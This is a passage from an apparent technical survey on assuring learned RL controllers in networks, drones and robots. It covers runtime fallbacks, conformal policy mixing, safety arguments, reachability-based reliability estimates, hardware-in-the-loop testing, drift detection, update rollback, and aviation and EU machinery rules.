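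One study compared three warning signs for Pensieve: unusual network speeds, disagreement among five separately trained policies, and disagreement among five estimates of future reward. It set the thresholds so that Pensieve performed equally well with each warning sign in familiar conditions. The policies were trained and tested on every pairing of six datasets, two of real recordings and four of artificial ones. This gave six tests in which training and test conditions matched and 30 in which they differed.

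When test conditions matched training conditions, Pensieve always beat the buffer rule. The protected versions, which could switch from Pensieve to the buffer rule, scored between the two because unnecessary switching lowered their performance. When conditions differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random. Switching in response to any of the three warning signs improved its average score. Using unusual network speeds as the warning sign gave the best average and the best worst case, while using disagreement about future reward gave the highest single score.

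Disagreement among policies worked badly, with an average score below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good habits, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold for disagreement then had to be set too high to detect a real shift. The fastest monitor needed about 0.5 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is short enough for video but fifty times the limit for link adaptation. A base station would have to run such a monitor alongside the policy instead of before every packet.

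Later work corrects the policy more selectively. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) search for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than conventional methods. This comparison excludes networks so bad that no method would work. For example, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, the learned controller Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, achieved 94 per cent less throughput than the conventional method BBR.

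The ReGuard system compares the two methods' decisions and derives simple rules that make the controller back off, push harder or carry on. Across Sage, Pensieve and a controller that assigns jobs to servers, the first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the performance gap in the worst cases found. Performance in normal conditions improved slightly, whereas retraining often made it worse. The rules take up a few kilobytes, and they increased Sage's use of its 10-millisecond interval from 41 per cent to about half.

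The rules offer no guarantee against failures that the search missed, and the search covers only the conditions an operator considers realistic. The rules' thresholds also come from normal traffic, so they may need adjustment when normal traffic changes.

*SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied video streaming over Starlink, where connections change with location and each handover between satellites. Adding run-time checks to learned controllers cut the share of sessions with severe stalls from 39.01 to 9.79 per cent on average. A fixed cautious rule can also prevent stalls, but it may lower picture quality on good connections. These results come from replaying recorded connections, so they do not show how viewers or other traffic would respond.

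### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

An operator may have a safe policy and want to use a newer one that promises better results. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, mix the two and use data from the safe policy to decide how far the mixture may depart from it. For each action a in situation x, the new probability is proportional to

min( π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x) )

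A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the new policy. Suppose a base station's safe policy chooses a cautious signal format 90 per cent of the time and a dense one 10 per cent, while the new policy chooses the cautious format 20 per cent of the time and the dense one 80 per cent. If the cautious format loses 2 per cent of packets and the dense one loses 20 per cent, the safe policy loses 3.8 per cent of packets overall and the new policy loses 16.4 per cent.

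For an operator who accepts losses of 10 per cent, the right value of β is 1.6. The two terms are then 0.2 and 0.16, so the mixture uses the dense format 44 per cent of the time and loses exactly 10 per cent. In practice, the failure rates are unknown, so the method estimates the mixture's risk by reweighting the safe policy's results and adds an allowance for limited data. It raises β from a low value until the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

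The guarantee covers only the average risk, so individual decisions can still be unsafe. It includes a small extra term that depends on how much β would change if one observation were different. It also requires the mix of situations to stay the same. If a new mast raises the dense format's failure rate to 50 per cent, the same mixture loses 23 per cent of packets. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating.

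The method needs the probability of each action under both policies, but many deployed controllers always choose a single command. It also suits decisions about packets, which are nearly independent, better than drone flight, where each action affects which states the drone meets next. A new flight policy can therefore change the mix of situations the drone meets, even if the weather and the motors stay the same. The published experiments cover medical answers, the selection of training data and the design of molecular sequences, and none tests the method on a robot in a closed loop.

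## Deciding to deploy, and keeping the evidence valid after updates

An engineer with a proof, a set of clean trials, a detector and a fallback controller still has to decide whether the machine may operate. A safety argument connects these pieces by breaking a claim, such as "this drone will not hit anyone", into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The claim applies only within an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A drone's domain might include wind up to 8 metres per second, a payload up to 200 grams and motors that can lift at least 1.5 times the drone's weight.

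The components' requirements must be compatible with each other. Suppose the fallback needs motors that can lift 1.5 times the drone's weight, but the wear detector raises an alarm only below 1.4. A drone whose motors can lift 1.45 times its weight then gets no alarm and has no dependable fallback, although both components meet their own requirements.

Multiplying failure rates can also give a misleading result if the engineer measured them in different conditions. If a drone's policy needs rescuing in 1 flight in 100 and the fallback fails in 1 rescue in 100, multiplying gives 1 crash in 10,000 flights. But if strong wind causes most of the rescues and the fallback fails half the time in strong wind, the true rate is closer to 1 in 200.

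*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends recording each learned component's assumptions about sensor quality, delay, distribution shift and operating domain, along with the requirements its outputs should satisfy. Engineers would keep these statements under version control and revise them whenever the model, its training data or the operating domain changes. In the drone example, such a list would show the gap between 1.4 and 1.5.

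*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The vehicle's developers drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that links each claim to its supporting evidence. It also describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 written requirements. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test rig.

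### Weighting each part of the operating domain

A proof usually covers one small set of starting states, while a decision to deploy concerns all of them. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, connect the two for an underwater robot that docks in a cage. They divide the possible starting states into small sets, each wide enough to allow for errors in the robot's position reading. For each set, they calculate everywhere the robot could go and check whether it could touch the cage. They then estimate how often the robot starts in each set and add up:

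failure probability = G₁ · (1 − p₁) + G₂ · (1 − p₂) + …

Here Gᵢ is the share of missions that start in set i, and pᵢ is the probability that a mission starting there stays safe. If the verifier gives only a yes or no, pᵢ is 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues call the total "reliability", although a lower number is better.

Suppose the robot first surveys an area in front of the cage and later one to the side. The table shows how the starting positions might change.

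| Starting position | Proof of safe docking | Share of starts, first area | Share of starts, second area |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the cage | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Slightly to one side | Yes | 25% | 35% |
| Far to one side | No | 5% | 25% |

The calculated failure probability rises from 5 to 25 per cent, although the policy, the robot and the cage are the same. Both figures are upper limits, because a missing proof does not mean the robot will crash. The operator could also exclude the third row from the operating domain and have a conventional controller first bring the robot to the front of the cage. If the second area also had a stronger current, the proofs would no longer apply.

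Dong and colleagues tested the method on a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, using 500 starting states and data from a water tank. The existing verification tool overestimated the reachable sets so much that nearly every starting state looked unsafe. They therefore skipped its approximation for rectified linear units that were certain to be on or off, which tightened the sets and cut the average calculation time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds. The estimated failure probability was higher than that from random simulation, as expected from a method that counts every possible collision. Many starting states were unsafe, which the researchers attribute to training that rewarded fast docking and ignored safety.

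To avoid damaging the robot, the researchers ran physical tests only from starting positions the method had classified as safe, so the tests could not show how many of the "unsafe" positions were false alarms. The weights are also less realistic than they look, because the researchers chose the starting positions at random in a tank, and a robot in a harbour would have a different distribution of starting positions. The method also needs a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so it has the same weaknesses as any closed-loop proof.

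### Testing the program that will run

Engineers verify the network as a list of numbers, but the device runs a binary, a file of machine code that also reads the sensors, converts units and sends commands. Three kinds of test run the binary in settings progressively closer to the final one, while a simulator supplies the physics.

In a software-in-the-loop test, the control program runs on an ordinary computer. This is fast enough for thousands of trials and reveals mistakes in the code around the network. For example, if the program gives the policy rotation rates in degrees per second instead of radians per second, every rotation seems 57 times too fast, and the simulated drone crashes at once.

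A processor-in-the-loop test runs the program, compiled for the chip it will use, on that chip. It reveals differences in arithmetic, memory shortages and how long each decision takes to compute. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test in their microrobot experiment, where the simulation paused while the chip computed.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes the pause. The finished device, with its real connectors and all its programs, exchanges signals with a computer that imitates the sensors and motors in real time. This can reveal delays that make commands late. For example, a policy that makes 500 decisions a second has 2 milliseconds for each. Even if it needs only 0.3 milliseconds, it will miss a deadline if a radio driver sometimes blocks the processor for 2 milliseconds. Engineers can also unplug a simulated sensor in mid-flight without losing a drone.

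None of these tests can reveal what the simulator omits, such as propeller vibration that disturbs the gyroscope.

### Machines that age and differ

An operating domain has to cover the condition of the machine as well as the weather. Operators can check some of this quickly before each flight. A drone whose motors can lift twice its weight hovers at half its maximum thrust. If wear reduces that lift to 1.5 times its weight, hovering takes two thirds of the maximum. A few seconds of hovering therefore show whether the drone still has the thrust its domain requires, though a motor that weakens only when hot could pass the check.

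Differences between devices limit what tests on a few of them can show. Suppose 2 per cent of the drones in a fleet have a faulty gyroscope. A test of ten randomly chosen drones has an 82 per cent chance of including no faulty ones, however many flights each drone makes. An engineer would have to choose 149 drones at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty drone.

Records from the field could fill such gaps, but small devices can't keep many. Storing twelve state variables and four commands at 32 bits each, 500 times a second, takes 32 kilobytes per second, so a megabyte lasts about half a minute. A common compromise is to overwrite the oldest data continuously and save the last half minute when an alarm occurs. Such records help explain failures but don't show how common each condition is. Counters can show this, and a thousand of them, one for each part of the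 operating domain, take up only 4 kilobytes. They supply the weights that Dong and colleagues' method needs.

### Drift in a telecom policy

Telecom engineers use "drift" to mean the decline of a model after deployment. In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini propose a system that would detect drift, switch to a rule-based fallback, retrain the policy and put it back into service without human help. The policy in their simulation divides radio capacity among urgent messages, large numbers of simple devices, and mobile broadband.

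Their detector averages three scores into an index. The first measures how far service figures such as throughput and delay are from normal, and the second measures how much the mix of states and actions has changed. The third is the network's uncertainty, which the system calculates at regular intervals or when one of the other scores is high. After a sudden, lasting change in the simulated conditions, the index soon rose for policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C.

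| Detector | Accuracy | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Prediction errors of a dynamics model | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Environment monitoring | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Falling reward | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The combined index beat the other detectors on every measure, although the claimed improvement of "up to 23.4%" matches none of the differences in accuracy. Judging by the figures, about half the test data came from after the change, and the index flagged about 11 per cent of normal data. At that setting, in a network where drift is present only 1 per cent of the time, one alarm in thirteen would be correct. A system that retrains after every alarm would then mostly replace its policy when there was no drift.

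Slow ageing is harder to detect than the sudden change in the experiment. While there is no alarm, the system keeps updating its reference for normal conditions with current data. If an amplifier weakens gradually, the reference may shift with it, and the index may never rise. The uncertainty score is also flawed because, for continuous decisions like these, Ameur and colleagues use the network's average predicted variance, which reflects noise in the outcomes more than gaps in the network's knowledge.

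They did not measure the fallback or the retraining. In their design, the retrained policy returns to service once a check shows that training has converged to acceptable performance. This check is much weaker than the tests a new policy needs.

### Retraining, remote updates and rollback

Retraining on the device produces a new, untested policy. If a thousand devices each retrain on their own data, they produce a thousand policies, and testing each with 459 clean trials would take 459,000 in total.

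One way round this is to prove safety for every policy the device could learn. In the earlier example of the machine with x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u, the range of possible states shrinks as long as the action stays within 0.1 of −x. If the device learns only a correction to −x, and separate code limits that correction to between −0.1 and 0.1, the proof holds whatever the new weights are. Retraining may still make the machine less efficient. The proof also depends on the coefficient of 1.1, which may be what changed.

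An operator that retrains the policy centrally and updates devices remotely can test the new version properly before release, then install it on a small part of the fleet first. If 100 drones each make ten flights a day, three days without a failure amount to 3,000 flights. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is then at most about 1 in 1,000 flights. This limit assumes that the flights are independent and that the 100 drones and the weather they fly in are representative of the rest of the fleet.

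An update has to replace the network together with everything that depends on it, including number ranges, detector thresholds and conversion code. Suppose the old version stored sensor readings with a range of −4 to 4, and the new version uses −8 to 8. If the conversion code doesn't change, a reading of 2 is still stored as the integer 64, which represents 4 in the new version.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. The device needs space for both versions, which is easy for a policy of a few kilobytes, and a way to detect failure that does not depend on the new program working. A drone should switch versions on the ground, partly because one network cannot use the values another has stored in its memory. Rollback does not restore the conditions in which the old version passed its tests. If a technician has since fitted a new sensor, the old policy may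 never have run with it.

### Which evidence to repeat

The table sets out what follows for three common changes, assuming that everything else stays the same.

| Evidence | New weights | New compiler, same weights | New sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about single decisions | Redo | Check that rounding stays within the margin | Check that sensor errors stay within the input set |
| Proof about whole journeys | Redo, unless it covers all permitted weights | Check rounding and timing | Redo if error or delay exceeds the assumed limits |
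| Failure-rate trials | Redo | Keep only if commands and timing match | Redo |
| Detector thresholds | Redo with flights by the new policy | Check that scores match | Redo with new recordings |
| Fallback's recoverable region | Keep | Check the fallback's own program | Redo if the fallback or monitor uses the sensor |

New weights affect the detector because the new policy may fly differently, and the detector could mistake its normal behaviour for a fault.

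A compiler can change results by reordering sums. In 64-bit floating point, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 in one order and 0.6 in another. Engineers can run recorded observations through the old and new binaries and compare the commands. With an integer network, they can require the commands to match exactly, since the order of addition makes no difference unless the hardware clips an intermediate sum. They should also check timing, because a compiler may slow the program without changing any commands.

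### What rules and standards ask

Aviation has the most specific plans for learned components, but they do not yet include a complete approval process for reinforcement learning controllers. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing the main technical standard, which they call ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before use. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

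The first issue also goes no higher than assurance level C. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A policy with sole control of an aircraft would be above that limit. Existing aviation practice sometimes allows a lower level for a component if an independent one guards against its failure, so a safety filter or fallback could also help a policy get certified.

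The 2025 presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due on 30 June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance and binding rules in parallel. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm (2026)*, a blog summary of the paper's opening chapters, notes that the guidance is not binding. According to the summary, EASA accepts that nobody can trace a learned output back to a written requirement, so it instead asks developers to define precisely the conditions the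 system can handle and to show that the training data represent them. EASA's announcement does not settle whether a policy may keep learning in service.

The binding rules are further behind. EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

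The EU Machinery Regulation applies to robots and other machines on the ground from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. A European Parliament summary lists the products that need an assessment by an outside body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This makes outside assessment compulsory for such components but does not ban learning in operation outright.

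It is less clear whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training even if learning then stopped. This is one company's interpretation, and Intertek has an interest in a broad one because it sells assessments. The category also covers only components that ensure a safety function. If a learned policy steers a rover but a conventional monitor performs the emergency stop, the manufacturer may be able to argue that the policy falls outside the category.
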